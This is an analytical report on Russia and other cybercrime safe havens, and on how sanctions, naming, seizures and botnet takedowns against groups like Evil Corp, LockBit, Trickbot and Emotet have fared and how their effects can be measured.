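The theory is also difficult to disprove, because almost anything the Russian police did would fit it. Recorded Future treats a lack of arrests as evidence of protection, brief detentions as a way to satisfy foreign critics, and mass arrests as the sacrifice of expendable people. The theory would be strongly undercut if a senior operator with known intelligence contacts received a long sentence for attacks on foreigners. Evidence that Russian agencies chose whom to arrest based on ordinary factors, such as complaints from Russian victims, would also count strongly against it.

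Rivalry between agencies might explain some of the same facts. Conti members suggested in their chats that the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic towards ransomware, while the police were on the Americans' side. If they were right, an operator's safety could depend on which agency noticed him first, even if nobody was managing the market. Both explanations can be partly true.

The safest conclusion is that an operator in Russia runs a real risk of arrest, especially if he harms Russians or attracts a lot of foreign attention, but little risk of a long sentence for attacking people abroad. Russian authorities can also keep a case against him open, which would give them a hold over him. There is no direct evidence that they have used Matveev's case this way.

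### Russia's stated position

Russian officials deny that their country shelters criminals. They say that Russia favours cooperation that runs through governments and respects national sovereignty. At the first session of the UN treaty talks in 2022, Russia's representative said that sovereignty, non-interference and human rights should guide the treaty. Seger notes that most participants found this cynical, because Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine four days earlier.

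Moscow also blames Washington for the lack of cooperation. In June 2021 Putin said that Russia would hand over cybercriminals if the United States did the same. Under Article 61, the offer could lawfully have covered only foreigners. In April 2022 an official of Russia's Security Council said that the Americans had closed the channel the two countries used to discuss cybercrime. Russian diplomats also object when other countries arrest Russian citizens, and in 2014 the Foreign Ministry called one such arrest a kidnapping.

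The complaint about cooperation has some truth to it. To convict someone of attacking a company in Texas, Russian prosecutors would normally need records and testimony from the victim, and after February 2022 they had little chance of getting either. This may be one reason the REvil cases ended up being about bank cards.

But a shortage of evidence can't explain every case. Russian police themselves found the emails linking "aqua" to Maksim Yakubets, the future leader of Evil Corp, years before relations collapsed. The United States was willing to help, yet there is no public sign that Russia ever tried Yakubets for stealing from Americans.

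### China, Iran and North Korea

China, Iran and North Korea have signed the new UN convention, but none has ratified it. They treat ordinary cybercriminals differently than Russia does, and there is much less public evidence about their approach.

China doesn't extradite its citizens, but its police do arrest people who build botnets. In 2021 the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 said that police had detained the creators of Mozi, a botnet of routers and video recorders with many victims in China. In 2017 Beijing police arrested employees of the company behind the Fireball malware, even though it had mainly infected computers abroad. The United States accuses Wang Yunhe, a Chinese citizen, of running the 911 S5 botnet, but it still couldn't count on China to hand him over. Police in Singapore arrested him in 2024.

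In 2018 US prosecutors charged two Iranians over SamSam, ransomware that disrupted Atlanta's city government, but did not accuse them of working for Iran's government. Neither man is known to have faced trial. Iran has no extradition treaty or diplomatic relations with the United States, so its government could leave the two men alone without having any arrangement with them.

North Korea probably has few independent operators to shelter. The government allows very few people to use the internet, and the North Koreans known for stealing money online generally work for the state.

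## Acting against operators who cannot be arrested

When an operator stays in a safe-harbor state, other governments can still make it harder for him to get paid and find people to work with. They can sanction him, publish his name, offer a reward for information about him, seize his cryptocurrency, go after the firms that host his servers, or have their military or intelligence agencies attack the servers. Governments have tested such measures longest on Evil Corp, Maksim Yakubets's gang in Moscow, which the United States first sanctioned in 2019.

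### Evil Corp before the sanctions

Yakubets belonged to an earlier gang, the Business Club, which ran the GameOverZeus botnet. Police took that botnet down in 2014. By June that year Yakubets, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov and other former members had a new one, Dridex, according to the National Crime Agency. They rented parts of it to affiliates. Criminals used Dridex to collect login details from hundreds of banks in more than 40 countries and stole more than $100 million, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Evil Corp, the Russia-Based Cybercriminal Group Behind Dridex Malware*. In mid-2017 the gang began using Dridex to install its own ransomware, BitPaymer, at large organisations.

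Yakubets brought his father, his brother and two cousins into Evil Corp, and members worked from offices in Moscow, including two cafés. The National Crime Agency thinks the gang arguably owed its success more to its skill at laundering money than to its software, which would have made its finances a sensible target.

In 2017 Yakubets married the daughter of Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior officer in Vympel, a secretive FSB unit. CrowdStrike's *International Authorities Indict, Sanction Additional INDRIK SPIDER Members* says Benderskiy's connection with the gang probably began then. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) says he helped the gang build relationships with intelligence officials, and that before 2019 Russian agencies had ordered the gang to attack and spy on NATO countries. The NCA hasn't described any of these operations, so outsiders can't check the claim.

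### December 2019

On December 5, 2019, US prosecutors unsealed charges against Yakubets and Igor Turashev, one of the gang's administrators, and the State Department offered rewards for information leading to their arrest. The Treasury sanctioned 17 people and seven organisations. They included businesses connected to one member, as well as people who handled the gang's money, according to Willkie's *OFAC designates Russia-based cybercriminal group* (2019).

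The asset freeze itself probably cost the gang little, because it covers only property under US jurisdiction. People who steal from American banks have good reason to keep their money elsewhere.

According to the National Crime Agency, Benderskiy then protected the gang by providing security for senior members and using his influence to make sure that the Russian authorities didn't pursue them. The agency hasn't published its evidence for this either, but Turashev, at least, didn't seem to be hiding. In December 2022 he and his company came third in a programming contest organised by the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force.

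### Why sanctions put pressure on victims and insurers

The US government can penalise an American company for paying a ransom to a gang in Moscow, even though it can't stop the gang from demanding one.

1. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) puts a gang or its leader on the sanctions list. From then on, Americans may not pay them.
2. The gang attacks a company, which now has to work out whom it would be paying. The ransom note gives only a brand name, so investigators compare the malware and the wallet addresses with those from earlier attacks.
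3. If the company gets this wrong, it may face a fine. Liability is strict, as the law firm Akerman explains, so OFAC can penalise a payer who had no idea that the recipient was under sanctions.
4. Anyone who helps with the payment runs the same risk. OFAC's guidance is also meant for insurers, banks and the specialists who investigate attacks, according to Inside Privacy's *OFAC Issues Updated Guidance on Ransomware Payments*. A firm that handles ransom payments every week has more to lose than a single victim, so it may refuse even when the victim is desperate to pay.
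5. Fewer victims pay the gang, and those who do may take longer or pay less.

OFAC can license a ransom payment in advance, but by default it refuses. Its *Updated Advisory on Potential Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) also describes steps that would count in a company's favour if it violated sanctions, including good defences before the attack and cooperation with the authorities afterwards. This gives victims a reason to call the police, who may learn something useful about the gang.

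Prohibiting ransom payments to sanctioned operators largely burdens people who have done nothing wrong. Security Boulevard's *US Treasury Again Threatens to Sanction Ransomware Victims* (2021) makes this objection in its title. A hospital without working backups may have to choose between a long shutdown and a payment that could be illegal. A company that has already paid without checking whether the recipient was sanctioned has a reason to keep quiet about it. OFAC doesn't appear to have publicly fined any victim for paying a ransom, so the policy probably works mainly by making lawyers and insurers cautious.

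Sanctions are also weaker when only one country imposes them. Britain sanctioned Yakubets in October 2024, almost five years after the United States. During those years a British company could in principle have paid him lawfully, as long as no American bank, insurer or negotiator took part.

### How renaming gets around sanctions

A gang makes the second step harder when it renames its ransomware. If the name on the ransom note isn't under sanctions, the victim and its insurer can argue that they have no reason to think the payment is illegal. That isn't a complete defence under strict liability, but it makes a penalty less likely and the payment easier to approve.

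Evil Corp stopped using Dridex after the sanctions. In mid-2020 it began attacking companies with new ransomware called WastedLocker, and by the end of 2021 it had also used Hades, PhoenixLocker, PayloadBIN and Macaw. The UK government's *UK sanctions members of notorious ‘Evil Corp’ cyber-crime gang* says the gang changed names to hide its activity and evade sanctions. But the last four programs shared much of their code, so anyone who linked one of them to Evil Corp could link the others by comparing the code.

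One victim of the PhoenixLocker ransomware paid $40 million, the largest ransom on record at the time. Press reports in 2021 identified the payer as CNA Financial, an American insurer that sells cyber insurance. CNA said the group responsible was not under sanctions.

From 2022 some members of Evil Corp used another group's ransomware. Ryzhenkov became an affiliate of LockBit, whose software many unconnected criminals used, so a LockBit ransom note did not link an attack to Evil Corp. CrowdStrike first noticed a connection between the two groups in October 2022, by tracing payments and comparing malware.

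This disguise was expensive because LockBit's core team usually took about 20% of each ransom. Ryzhenkov also had to rely on LockBit's servers, and the police seized those servers and identified him from the data on them.

### Did the 2019 measures work?

The National Crime Agency says the sanctions and charges against Evil Corp damaged the group's brand, made ransoms harder to collect and left members distrustful and paranoid. Many abandoned their online accounts and restricted their movements. James Babbage, a director general at the agency, said in 2024 that the harm attributed to the group had fallen significantly since 2019.

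The same events can also be read as evidence that the gang adapted.

| After December 2019 | Sign of damage | Sign of adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Evil Corp gave up Dridex | It lost a botnet that it had built and rented out | It found another way into companies within months |
| It used five new ransomware names by the end of 2021 | Each change took work and cost it a known brand | Some victims still paid |
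| One victim paid $40 million | It had moved from mass attacks to a few rich targets | It collected a record ransom while under sanctions |
| Ryzhenkov joined LockBit | He had to share his ransoms and depend on others | He kept attacking companies |
| Members became more secretive | They trusted each other less and travelled less | They stayed free |

The gang gave up a well-known product and handed a fifth of its income to LockBit, which is the best evidence that the 2019 action damaged it. Criminals wouldn't normally do either if victims were still paying them as readily as before. This evidence doesn't depend on the judgement of the National Crime Agency, which supported the action and so is assessing its own work.

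Babbage's claim about reduced harm is harder to assess because the agency gave no figures, and a fall in the harm "attributed" to a group could just mean that the group was hiding better. If investigators fail to recognise renamed ransomware, its victims are not counted in Evil Corp's total.

Part of the decline came from a split between Yakubets and Turashev that began in mid-2019, months before the sanctions. Turashev left to develop separate ransomware called DoppelPaymer. The National Crime Agency says, plausibly, that the December measures made the split worse.

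The gang still had substantial income after 2019. The agency estimates that Evil Corp extorted at least $300 million over more than a decade, and the single PhoenixLocker payment equals about 13% of that figure. The measures probably made Evil Corp poorer and less important than it would otherwise have been, without coming close to stopping it.

### The sanctions of October 2024

Britain listed 16 people linked to Evil Corp, nine of whom were already under US sanctions. The United States added seven people and two organisations, and CrowdStrike's list shows three people under Australian sanctions: Yakubets, Turashev and Ryzhenkov. The BBC's *UK reveals father and son at heart of Evil Corp hackers* reported that all three countries had sanctioned the 16, but only Britain listed them all.

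The new names included people close to the hackers, among them Benderskiy and Yakubets's father, Viktor. The National Crime Agency accuses Viktor of helping to launder the gang's money. He had told the BBC in 2021 that he was innocent.

Sanctioning a protector could work differently from sanctioning a gang. Benderskiy doesn't collect ransoms, so victims' payments matter little to him directly, but he runs several private security companies that foreign banks and clients now have a reason to avoid. If well-connected Russians lose business abroad for protecting hackers, fewer may be willing to do it. The governments published no estimate of what Benderskiy owned or earned outside Russia, so the sanctions may do little more than embarrass him.

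### SocGholish

After Evil Corp stopped using Dridex, it got into many companies through SocGholish. The operators of SocGholish hack WordPress sites and show visitors a fake browser update. Installing it gives the operators access to the computer, which they can pass on to ransomware gangs. The Shadowserver Foundation treats the operators as a separate group that has allegedly supplied Evil Corp since at least 2018. An operation against SocGholish therefore hurts one of Evil Corp's suppliers and may not affect Evil Corp's members at all.

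In June 2026, police from the Netherlands, Canada, the United States and Germany removed SocGholish malware from 14,971 websites and took down 106 servers and domains, according to the Dutch police's *International law enforcement initiate hunt on malware group SocGholish*. A technique that Canadian investigators helped develop also disinfected 2,488 computers, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits SocGholish* (2026).

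The police appear to have arrested nobody. The Dutch police, Operation Endgame and Palmer's *Operation Endgame Disrupts Network Linked to Major Ransomware Gang* (2026) do not mention any arrests. Security Point Break's blog post *SocGholish Takedown* (2026) says that police disrupted the operation by removing its malware, not through arrests. Operation Endgame has announced arrests after other rounds, so its silence about this one is fairly good evidence that there were none.

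The operators are therefore free to hack more websites. The Dutch police say login details for 1.4 million WordPress sites have leaked, more than 90 times the number of sites they cleaned. Police urged the owners to change their passwords and gave the leaked details to services that warn people affected by leaks.

It is unclear how much of SocGholish survived. The FBI's *Gootloader Malware Using SEO Poisoning and Compromised Websites to Gain Initial Access* (2026) counts 1,509 hacked sites as "still active" between April and July 2026. That is about a tenth of the number cleaned, but the count includes sites used by other groups and starts two months before the operation.

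### Money and hosting firms

Seizing an operator's cryptocurrency, as the FBI did with Qakbot's alleged leader, hurts him even if he never leaves Moscow. But other criminals learn from each seizure which wallets and exchanges to avoid.

Governments can also sanction the cryptocurrency exchanges that turn ransoms into ordinary money. OFAC sanctioned one called SUEX in September 2021, as Morgan Lewis' *OFAC Issues Updated Advisory on Sanctions Risks for Facilitating Ransomware Payments* (2021) notes. Sanctioning one exchange can inconvenience many gangs at once, but it also cuts off honest customers, and the criminals may find another exchange. Garantex, a Russian exchange that the United States sanctioned in April 2022, kept operating for almost three years, until police seized its domains.

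Hosting firms are attractive targets because they too serve many gangs at once. Even a bulletproof host has to buy equipment and rent internet connections, and suppliers that keep dealing with it after it is sanctioned risk penalties. But the host can change its name, as Evil Corp did. In July 2025 the United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian host, for serving ransomware gangs and password thieves. Four months later it sanctioned a British company, Hypercore, which it called a front for Aeza.

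The case of Media Land, another Russian host, suggests that sanctions may matter less than what happens inside Russia. Its owner, Alexander Volosovik, known as "yalishanda", had hosted files for Dridex, and his company had served LockBit and Black Basta. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land in November 2025, according to Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026). Yet Volosovik still had customers in late April 2026, when one complained on a criminal forum that the service had been down for days. The forum banned Volosovik, and regular customers left.

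Intel 471 then found a Russian court record from April 30 showing that a Moscow court had put Volosovik under house arrest in a payment fraud case. The prosecution explains the sudden collapse better than sanctions that were already five months old. The sanctions may have made Volosovik less useful to someone in Moscow and so more likely to face charges, but there is no public evidence of that.

The European Union sanctioned Media Land and Volosovik only in July 2026, after his service had collapsed. According to Willkie (2026), they were part of a package of nine people and four organisations that the EU announced alongside new British sanctions, the first time the EU and Britain had acted together in this way. The Council of the European Union also prepared a sanctions listing for Vitaly Kovalev, the alleged leader of Trickbot, whom Britain and the United States had sanctioned in 2023.

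Intel 471 reports that newer hosting firms have been entering the market as older ones fail. Customers of the newer firms may get worse service for a while, because a host needs time to earn a reputation for reliability.

### Military and intelligence operations

Soldiers and spies can attack a server in a country whose police won't seize it. In autumn 2020 the Washington Post reported that US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, had attacked Trickbot to help protect that year's presidential election. Someone had cut the infected computers off from the operators by sending them a new configuration file that made them look for orders at their own address. Someone had also filled the operators' database with records of millions of invented victims. But the operators recovered and went on to work with Conti.

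A second operation may have had a more lasting effect. In October 2021 the websites of REvil, the gang behind the Kaseya attack, went offline again after a brief return. Reuters reported that American agencies and other countries had hacked the gang's servers. One of its remaining leaders wrote on a forum that someone had compromised his server and was looking for him, and then left. The FSB arrested members of the gang three months later, so it's hard to know whether REvil would otherwise have recovered.

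This kind of operation can frighten operators who feel safe from the police, and it can be quick when an attack on a hospital or an election is imminent. It also has less obvious drawbacks. Spies who break a server may lose the chance to keep reading what is on it, and prosecutors may be unable to use secretly obtained evidence in court. The server may also belong to an innocent company in a friendly country, whose government may object to a foreign military operation there. Governments rarely publish the results, so outsiders have few ways to tell whether an operation worked.

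### Naming LockBit's leader

Publishing an operator's name costs a government little. His partners may then worry that the police are watching him, and corrupt officials and other criminals learn whom to extort. Offering a reward also gives everyone around him a reason to betray him, and the government pays only if the information is useful.

But a reward is hard for someone in Moscow to earn. An informer who helps the Americans risks prosecution in Russia, and even excellent information won't lead to an arrest if the suspect stays there. The reward for Yakubets has been on offer since 2019, and there is no public sign that he has been arrested.

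In February 2024 the National Crime Agency and the FBI led Operation Cronos, which combined exposure of the LockBit gang with several other measures. Police seized 34 servers, froze 200 cryptocurrency accounts, obtained more than 1,000 decryption keys and arrested two suspects in Poland and Ukraine, according to the software company ManageEngine.

LockBit's administrator, "LockBitSupp", was still free. He had been so confident of his anonymity that he offered $10 million to anyone who could discover his name. In May 2024 the United States, Britain and Australia identified him as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and sanctioned him. US prosecutors charged him over attacks on more than 2,500 victims that brought in at least $500 million, according to VPN Central's *Ransomware Market Consolidates Around Qilin, LockBit 5.0, The Gentlemen, and Hyflock*. The US government also offered up to $10 million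 for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

The police also embarrassed the gang by taking over the website where LockBit had threatened to publish stolen files and using it for their own announcements. On September 30, 2024, they posted eight boxes there with a 30-hour countdown, a tactic the gang had used to frighten its victims. When the time ran out, the police used the boxes to announce recent arrests and the charges against Ryzhenkov. Spanish police had detained one of the main people who ran LockBit's infrastructure and seized nine servers.

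Khoroshev's listing also made LockBit a much worse disguise for Evil Corp, because a payment to LockBit could now break sanctions too. CrowdStrike reported in October 2024 that it had last seen Evil Corp use LockBit's ransomware in the second quarter of that year. The timing is consistent with the listing being the reason, but Evil Corp might also have stopped using it because the police had read LockBit's records.

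### LockBit in 2026

LockBit was quiet for most of 2025. Its reputation suffered again that year when someone hacked the gang and published a database containing nearly 60,000 bitcoin addresses, thousands of messages to victims, and unencrypted passwords. The incident-response company Arete expected the leak to deter affiliates.

In September 2025 the gang released LockBit 5.0 and asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500. Researchers found at least a dozen organisations attacked with LockBit ransomware that month, but half of the attacks used an older version whose tools leaked in 2022. Infosecurity Magazine's *New LockBit Ransomware Victims Identified by Security Researchers* points out that criminals with no connection to Khoroshev could have carried out those attacks.

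LockBit's comeback was brief. It listed 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter and enough for fourth place among ransomware groups, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). That was about 8% of all listed victims, compared with 20% to 30% before Operation Cronos. LockBit listed fewer victims in each following quarter and had fallen out of the top ten by the third, according to Pogorelec's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). Researchers described affiliates who had moved to rival gangs and may not have wanted to return.

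Unlike Evil Corp, LockBit kept its name. It needs a famous brand to attract affiliates, so renaming would hurt it more. But Arete argues that as long as LockBit uses the name, the sanctions on Khoroshev should discourage victims from paying.

LockBit also changed its targets. Americans had been more than half of its victims, but in early 2026 they were only 21%, while Brazil, Italy and Turkey made up larger shares. Check Point Research suspects that the gang is avoiding countries that pursue it, though the gang may just have recruited affiliates from other places. Sanctions may be another reason, since a Brazilian company with no American ties has less to fear from OFAC for paying a ransom.

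No one can say how much naming Khoroshev contributed to LockBit's decline, because the seizures, arrests, sanctions and 2025 leak all hurt the gang in the same period. Its decline did not reduce ransomware overall. In the third quarter of 2026, 117 groups listed 2,830 victims, the highest quarterly total on record.

Those lists of victims don't measure what the gangs earn. A gang mostly names victims who haven't paid, so sanctions that stop people from paying could make its list longer while reducing its income. Payment rates are near their lowest ever. In nearly 80% of the cases described in Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), the victim paid nothing. But Coveware, which helps companies respond to ransom demands, attributes this mainly to better recovery and to victims' doubts that thieves will delete stolen data. It doesn't mention sanctions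 as a reason.

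## Checking whether a takedown lasted

In October 2020 Microsoft used a US court order to disable Trickbot's servers, around the time of US Cyber Command's reported operation against the botnet. Within weeks Microsoft announced that it and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had found. Trickbot's operators kept setting up new servers and ran the botnet for more than a year afterward.

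The 94% figure was a fair measure of the defenders' work but a poor guide to whether the operators could continue. Anyone judging a takedown has to decide what to count and for how long, and estimate what would probably have happened without it.

### What to count

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Infected machines | How many victims still need help | Machines can stay infected long after the operators lose control of them |
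| Active servers | Whether the operators are rebuilding | Operators can rent new servers within hours |
| Spam volume | Whether spammers can still send as much | Spammers can switch botnets, and many botnets no longer send spam |
| Ransom payments | Whether criminals earn less | Victims may refuse to pay for other reasons |
| The crew's later work | Whether the people have stopped | Investigators may need years to link them to new malware |

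The best measure of a takedown's success depends on its aim. The number of machines that still take orders from the operators shows whether police disabled the botnet. What the operators do next shows whether police stopped them. If the aim was to protect victims, their losses matter most.

A takedown can work even if the cleanup largely fails, as happened with Conficker, a huge botnet that defenders sinkholed. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole's records to study how the cleanup had gone after six years. *Assessing the Aftermath* notes that millions of machines kept the malware for years, even though they were contacting the defenders.

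Spam was once a good measure of botnet infections because most large botnets sent it. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) cites Symantec's estimate that spam fell from 6 trillion messages a month to just under 1 trillion by 2012, and warns that spam had become less representative of infections.

In *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, Smeets, MacColl and colleagues propose judging an operation by how severe and broad it is, how long it lasts, how easily criminals can reverse it, and what signal it sends. They also separate effects on one gang from effects on the whole criminal market. The two can differ because a gang's customers can move to a rival when it disappears.

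Another useful measure is whether customers get what they paid for. *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026) concludes that partly disrupting the delivery of goods is an effective way to damage an illicit market, because it makes the market less efficient and reduces sellers' earnings. If so, the repeated seizures of StealC's servers may have done more good than its survival suggests.

### How long, and compared with what

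Qakbot's operators were sending infected emails again within four months of the botnet's takedown. Emotet took ten months to return. Anyone checking after six weeks would have counted both takedowns as successes.

A sensible schedule is to count every week for the first two months, check again after six months and a year, and follow the people for several years. Waiting longer catches more returns, but it also gives other events more time to affect the numbers.

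The simplest baseline is the level just before the takedown. It works badly if the numbers were already falling or change with the seasons. Botnets also sometimes stop operating without a takedown. The operators of one called Swizzor stopped spreading new malware in February 2011 for no known reason, according to eWeek's *Botnet Takedowns*. If police had seized a few of its servers that January, they would probably have attributed the halt to the seizure.

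A better baseline is a forecast from the earlier trend and season, or the record of similar botnets that police left alone.

### Where the six-week figure comes from

People often repeat that the effects of botnet takedowns fade within about six weeks. The figure comes from *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*, a 2015 study of spam by Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues. They analysed 127 billion messages that reached a single spam trap, a domain whose email addresses nobody had ever published or used. The messages came from 260 internet providers in 60 countries over ten years.

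The researchers calculated a weekly spam rate for each provider by dividing the number of addresses sending spam by the number of customers. They then predicted each week's rate from the previous week's rate and factors such as national income and the rate at neighbouring providers. They added a term to this model for each of seven weeks, starting with the week of a takedown. A coefficient of *b* means that the rate changed by a factor of e^*b*, so −0.245 means a drop of about 22%. Adding up the weekly coefficients gives the total effect.

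They tested 12 events, mostly takedowns. In six, spam fell significantly in the first week. By the sixth week it was lower in only three. These are half of the results:

| Event | Method | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Cutting off a hosting company | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Bredolab, 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
| Rustock, 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% |
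| Kelihos, 2011 | Cutting communications | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Hermes-Carberp, 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Virut, 2013 | Cutting communications | −21.7% | +113.8% |

After the sixth week the researchers found no further significant changes that they could attribute to a takedown, but this doesn't mean that spam had returned to its old level. It was higher than before after most of the events, and still clearly lower after Bredolab and Rustock.

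The study also measured spam from all botnets together. A spammer who lost Rustock could rent another botnet, so the results can't show how long any one botnet stayed down.

The two events that involved arrests had opposite results. Both large, lasting drops followed physical seizures of servers, but two cases are too few to show that seizures work better. Spamit.com, a business that paid spammers, also closed a few weeks before the Bredolab takedown, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

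Edwards and colleagues acknowledge that their trap may have caught only a few unsophisticated gangs, and that a statistical model of this kind can't establish what caused a change. The data were also erratic. At one Pakistani provider, the rate rose more than 800-fold in a week. The researchers think better spam filters and stricter rules for card payments probably did more than takedowns to reduce spam over the decade.

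### Attacks for hire after two waves of seizures

A second six-week result comes from booters, services that flood a target with traffic for a fee. Some booters use botnets, but many bounce traffic off other people's badly configured servers. *Assessing the Aftermath* examined two waves of seizures. In December 2022 the FBI took 49 domains from 48 of the largest booters, and police arrested seven people. In May 2023 US authorities took 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had lost domains in the first wave.

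Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave came back.

The researchers compared weekly attack numbers with those expected from the earlier trend and the season. The numbers came from two networks of decoy servers that record attacks, alerts from customers of the security company NETSCOUT, and the totals that booters publish about themselves. After the first wave, the model's coefficients imply drops of about 39% and 43% at the two decoy networks, 16% in NETSCOUT's count of the kind of attack booters mostly sell, and 13% in the booters' own totals. Attack numbers recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect in any of the four sources.

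Even the first drop may be partly seasonal, since attacks often decline around Christmas. Two of the four sources also showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there was no comparable wave of seizures.

Visits to the booters' websites made the takedowns look much more successful than attack numbers did. The replacement sites drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals had, and visits stayed low after attack numbers recovered. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of self-reported attacks, had survived both waves, and new services made up for much of the loss.

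Still, 23 of the 48 booters in the first wave didn't return, and police had arrested only a few of the people behind them. Some operators tried to sell their code or advertised for freelance programming work. Losing a domain and fearing the next raid can apparently be enough to make operators of small businesses like these quit.

The booter and spam studies are separate evidence, about different crimes roughly a decade apart. But both measured the total volume of a crime, so neither supports a rule that a botnet comes back after six weeks.

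### Three malware networks in 2015 and 2016

Ife and colleagues followed three malware networks individually, using download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security software. They sampled one day a week for a year, starting in October 2015, and counted downloads of each kind of malware and the servers that supplied them.

The first was Dridex. Police arrested one of its operators in August 2015, and that autumn they and their partners spent about 60 days redirecting its traffic to sinkholes. The number of servers delivering Dridex rose throughout the operation and until the end of February, then declined for the rest of the study.

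In December 2015, police took down servers used by Dorkbot, a worm that also spread on USB sticks. The worm's network activity dipped briefly and then became as erratic as before.

Upatre was a loader that installed Dyre, a type of bank-fraud malware. Russian officers arrested Dyre's operators in Moscow that November, and Upatre's activity fell sharply over the following weeks. From mid-April, Upatre's operators used different domains and many more kinds of other malware to spread it.

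The Dridex result is the hardest to interpret. Ife and colleagues suggest that the operators may have expanded in retaliation. But they counted the servers that delivered malware to new victims, and the sinkhole may have targeted the separate servers that controlled machines already infected. The operators could have been losing those machines while hurrying to infect new ones. The takedown would have looked like a failure in January, but by August the operation was much smaller, and nobody knows why.

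The collapse of Upatre, the program that delivered Dyre, is the best evidence here for the value of arrests, but police also seized servers in the same operation. The researchers couldn't explain how action against Dyre had reduced Upatre downloads.

### Ransomware groups and ransom payments

Ransomware groups name many of their victims on leak sites, so researchers can check whether a group kept working after police acted. *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, 2024) covers 12,250 victims named by 134 groups, and 29 actions against such groups. The actions included arrests, sanctions, frozen cryptocurrency, free decryption tools and seizures of leak sites.

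In 12 of the 29 cases, the group had stopped or changed its name before the authorities acted. In the other 17, eight groups continued, seven stopped and two returned under new names. Groups that continued typically named fewer victims than before. Groups stopped most often after the seizure of a leak site, although nine of the 13 experts the researchers interviewed had expected such seizures to be mainly symbolic.

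The group Egregor stopped after police arrested some of its affiliates in February 2021, but another group, Cl0p, continued after police arrested six people who had allegedly laundered its money. Police did not announce the arrest of either group's leader, and a simple count of arrests would leave out that fact, which matters most.

The researchers treated a group as stopped if it named no new victims, but its members could have joined other groups. Some groups would have stopped soon even without police action. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average kind of ransomware lasted 70 days in 2022. Police tend to choose larger groups, which may last longer, so that average is only a rough baseline.

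Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student* reports a similar success rate from Meurs's doctoral research. He had unusual access because he spent four years working with Dutch police cyber teams, but his doctorate doesn't independently confirm his earlier paper.

Ransom payments are closer to what victims care about. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, found that the payments financial firms reported to it fell from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, after police acted against the large groups LockBit and ALPHV, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The number of incidents barely changed, from just over 1,500 to 1,476, so the average payment per incident fell from about $730,000 to about $500,000.

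The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law gives police some of the credit. That is plausible, but the Center also reports that the share of victims who pay fell from half in the early 2020s to about a quarter by mid-2025, and better backups could explain much of that drop. The groups Qilin and Akira replaced those that police had weakened, and leak sites listed a record number of victims in 2025, according to Google Cloud. Police seem to have damaged particular groups more than they damaged the ransomware business.

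### GameOver Zeus: a botnet broken while its leader stayed free

GameOver Zeus is the best evidence that police can end a botnet without arresting its leader. It infected between 500,000 and a million computers. Criminals used it to steal more than $100 million and to spread Cryptolocker, an early ransomware. Its leader, Evgeniy Bogachev, lived in Anapa, a Russian resort on the Black Sea.

GameOver Zeus was a peer-to-peer botnet. If a machine lost contact with its peers, the malware could calculate 1,000 backup domain names a week and try them. Researchers had tried to take over the botnet before, but Bogachev had recovered it.

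On June 2, 2014, the FBI announced a joint operation with police in other countries and several security companies. They had redirected the machines' connections to one another, seized servers and used court orders to block the backup domains, all at about the same time. This left Bogachev with no working channel for regaining control.

In July the US Justice Department reported that all or nearly all the active infected machines were contacting only a substitute server that the court had authorised, so Bogachev had lost control of his botnet. The number of infected machines had fallen by just 31%, so most of his victims still had his malware.

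That same month, researchers found spam carrying a modified GameOver Zeus that no longer used the peer-to-peer network. It infected thousands of computers but stayed much smaller than the original. Whoever released it evidently had the code, but would have had to infect new machines.

US prosecutors charged Bogachev, and in 2015 the US government offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction, but nobody has caught him.

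The takedown permanently disabled Bogachev's botnet and protected its victims from further orders, but it left an experienced crew able to start another. Maksim Yakubets and other former members were already running Dridex by June 2014. Arresting Bogachev might not have prevented that, because Yakubets would still have been free.

### How Trickbot helped Emotet return

Emotet was a loader that infected more than 1.6 million computers in the ten months before police took it down in January 2021. Ukrainian police arrested two people who allegedly helped run it, but not its leader. Police in several countries seized its servers, and in April they used the botnet's update system to remove the malware from victims' computers.

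The operation was thorough and kept Emotet away for about ten months. In November 2021, computers infected with Trickbot began downloading a new version of Emotet. Its operators didn't have to start from nothing, because Trickbot's operators had a working botnet that could install it.

Emotet thus returned partly because the attempts to stop Trickbot a year earlier had failed. Microsoft's action and the reported military operation had forced Trickbot's operators to rebuild, but the operators remained free and still had infected machines and usable code. In February 2021 US authorities arrested Alla Witte, a Latvian programmer accused of writing code for Trickbot, but the botnet kept running.

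Emotet sent spam in bursts until 2023 and then went quiet. An evaluator who looked only at 2021 would miss that, but the quiet would be hard to credit to a takedown two years earlier.

### Arrests and returns compared

The table includes one more case, Mega-D, a spam botnet that eWeek presumed dead after the FBI arrested its leader in 2010.

| Botnet and year of action | Was a leader arrested? | Did the botnet or its people return? |
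|---|---|---|
| Mega-D, 2010 | Yes | No known return |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | No | Only a small copy of the botnet; associates ran Dridex |
| Dyre, 2015 | Operators arrested; unclear whether they included the leader | Botnet no; remaining members moved to Trickbot |
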